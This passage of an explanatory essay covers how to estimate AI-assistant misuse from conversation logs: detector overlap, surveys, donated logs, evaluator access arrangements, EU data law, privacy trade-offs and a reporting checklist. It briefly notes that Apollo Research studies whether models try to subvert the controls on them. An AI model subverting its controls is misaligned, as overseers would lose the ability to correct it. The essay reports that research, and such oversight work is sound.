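| 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 45 | 65 | 67 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 15 |

In the last row, the first detector caught everything the second one caught, so the estimate equals the number already found. The analyst would conclude that nothing was missed, although a fifth of the cases were missed.

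Two models that read the same summaries will both miss fraud that the summaries don't reveal. On average, only 67.5 of the 75 fraud conversations are recognisable from their summaries, so even if the models' mistakes on those were unrelated, the estimated total would be about 67.5. A better second source would use different evidence, such as payment records, complaints from victims or a bank's fraud reports. It would also need to be compiled separately, because if investigators build their list by following up the first detector's flags, the overlap will be large however much both have missed.

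The estimate can also be too high. If one detector works well mainly in English and the other mainly in Tamil, few cases will appear on both lists, and the analyst will infer many missed cases that don't exist. False alarms inflate the estimate even more. Suppose each list also contains 50 harmless conversations, with none on both lists. The calculation becomes 110 × 100 / 40, or 275 cases, nearly four times the true number. People therefore have to confirm the flagged conversations before the calculation, which they can do in a safety run.

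With three or more detectors, an analyst can estimate some of the dependence between them. However many detectors there are, they cannot reveal a kind of fraud that none of them can find. The estimate also covers only the conversations that the detectors searched, not any that the company excluded.

### Surveys and donated logs

Researchers can survey people outside a company's data, including users of other assistants and open-weight models, and business customers whose conversations the company may not analyse. Surveys work well for common uses but poorly for crimes, which few people will admit to.

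One remedy is randomised response. Each person asked about fraud secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If a share $\lambda$ of people answer "yes", the estimated share who have committed fraud is $2\lambda-1$. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error is about one percentage point, 20 times the 0.05% share of fraud accounts in the invented example.

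Outsiders can use donated logs to check labels against what people wrote. ChatGPT users can export their complete history, and researchers can pay them to share it, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did in four countries. Researchers can then apply a company's published prompts to the donated conversations and see whether the labels are wrong more often in one language or country than in another. Donors can also explain what they wanted and give context that a reader can't get from the text, such as whether someone who asked if ice reduces pimples was a pharmacist at work.

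Donations could also help measure coverage error. OpenAI excludes people who opted out of training from its studies, but their exports should still include their conversations. Suppose 20% of donors had opted out, and 40% of their conversations were for work, compared with 27% for the other donors. If donors were typical of all users, excluding those who had opted out would make the measured share of work 0.2 × (40 − 27) = 2.6 percentage points too low.

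People who donate their conversation logs are not typical users. They have to hear about the study, trust the researchers and, usually, want the payment. They can also delete embarrassing conversations before exporting the rest. Donated logs are therefore more useful for checking labels of ordinary use than for estimating rates of misuse.

### What outsiders can see

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the companies release only summary statistics, which outside researchers cannot re-analyse. An outsider can recalculate a margin of error or notice that two releases used different units, but cannot relabel the conversations, try another number of clusters or find out what a threshold removed.

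In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from the independent evaluator METR "employee-like" access. According to Dmytro Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look “Under the Hood”* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, the six researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require them to remove some kinds of information, including customer data. That rule suggests that METR's staff might come across customer data, but it does not establish that they may sample users' conversations and check Claude's labels.

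OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI offers them materials such as model checkpoints, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment, according to the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR, for example, will examine records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

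These assessors will read many logs, mostly of models being trained, tested or used by OpenAI's own staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) lists transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and does not mention users' conversations. The training data might include some of these, because OpenAI trains on the chats of consumers who have not opted out. But reading them would not show how well OpenAI labels its current traffic.

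So none of these arrangements is known to let evaluators check a published figure about use or misuse. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. However, the terms allow Transluce to ask for more access, and it will report what OpenAI approved or declined. If it asked for a sample of user conversations, the public would learn whether OpenAI agreed.

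Readers cannot repeat an evaluation that relied on inside access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A check on conversation labels should be easier to publish. For example, an evaluator could report, without quoting any user, that a label caught 80% of fraud and wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations.

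### What the law provides

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some outside researchers a legal right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator must first vet the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. The company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

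This right of access covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, a designation that requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators adopted the act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and wrote it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. Article 40 therefore applies to conversation logs only if an assistant counts as one of these services. Even then, a regulator might approve access to aggregated results instead of the conversations.

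European data protection law lets users demand a copy of their own data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2026 study by Karnam and colleagues that collected ChatGPT histories this way. Researchers who rely on this right can get conversations only from users who choose to share them.

In the United States, companies have also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic says signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to examine usage logs.

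### The case against wider access

Most users have not agreed to let outside researchers read the private things they tell an assistant. Many conversations also concern people who never used the assistant, such as a patient whose doctor asks it for help with a letter. Removing names does not fully protect any of these people.

Each additional organisation that holds the data is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. It also reported that attackers tried to reach internal data in May through an accidentally exposed part of its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information and treats both incidents as near misses. An outside evaluator with a copy of millions of private conversations would be a much more attractive target.

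Wider access could also make the data less representative. If users expected strangers to read their conversations, some would stop asking about sensitive subjects or run an open-weight model on their own computer instead. The checks would then be more thorough but cover less of what people do with AI.

These are strong reasons not to release raw logs or send copies to every qualified university, but weaker reasons not to let a few inspectors read a limited sample on the company's premises, where some employees can already open flagged conversations. If inspectors read 2,000 random conversations from the invented company's 8,000,000, each conversation would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of being read. Those 2,000 would contain only one or two frauds on average, so the inspectors would also need to read flagged conversations. In the invented sample, nearly half of the flagged conversations belong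 to innocent people.

Some outside checks need no user data. Researchers could write a set of test conversations, withhold the correct labels and ask the company to run the set through its usual process. The researchers would then calculate error rates from the labels the company returned. This would not show how the process handles real traffic, and a company might process a test more carefully than its daily work. But it is a sensible first step because it would give outsiders an independent measurement with almost no risk to privacy.

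### What a published analysis should report

Companies could make many of their figures easier to judge simply by publishing more about how they produced them. Some details would help offenders, such as which kinds of fraud a label usually misses. A company could give those to an inspector and publish a range. Otherwise, an analysis of conversation logs should report:

- the frame, meaning the products, plans, countries and dates it covers, with the number of conversations and accounts
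- each exclusion and the share of conversations it removed, with banned accounts listed separately
- the unit of counting (messages, conversations or accounts), how the analysts drew the sample and any weights they applied
- the sensitivity and specificity of each label by language and other important groups, with margins of error and the number of unflagged conversations that people checked
- the share of conversations in clusters that thresholds, audits or reviewers hid or merged
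- every change to the models, prompts, categories or exclusions since the last edition, with at least one period analysed both ways.
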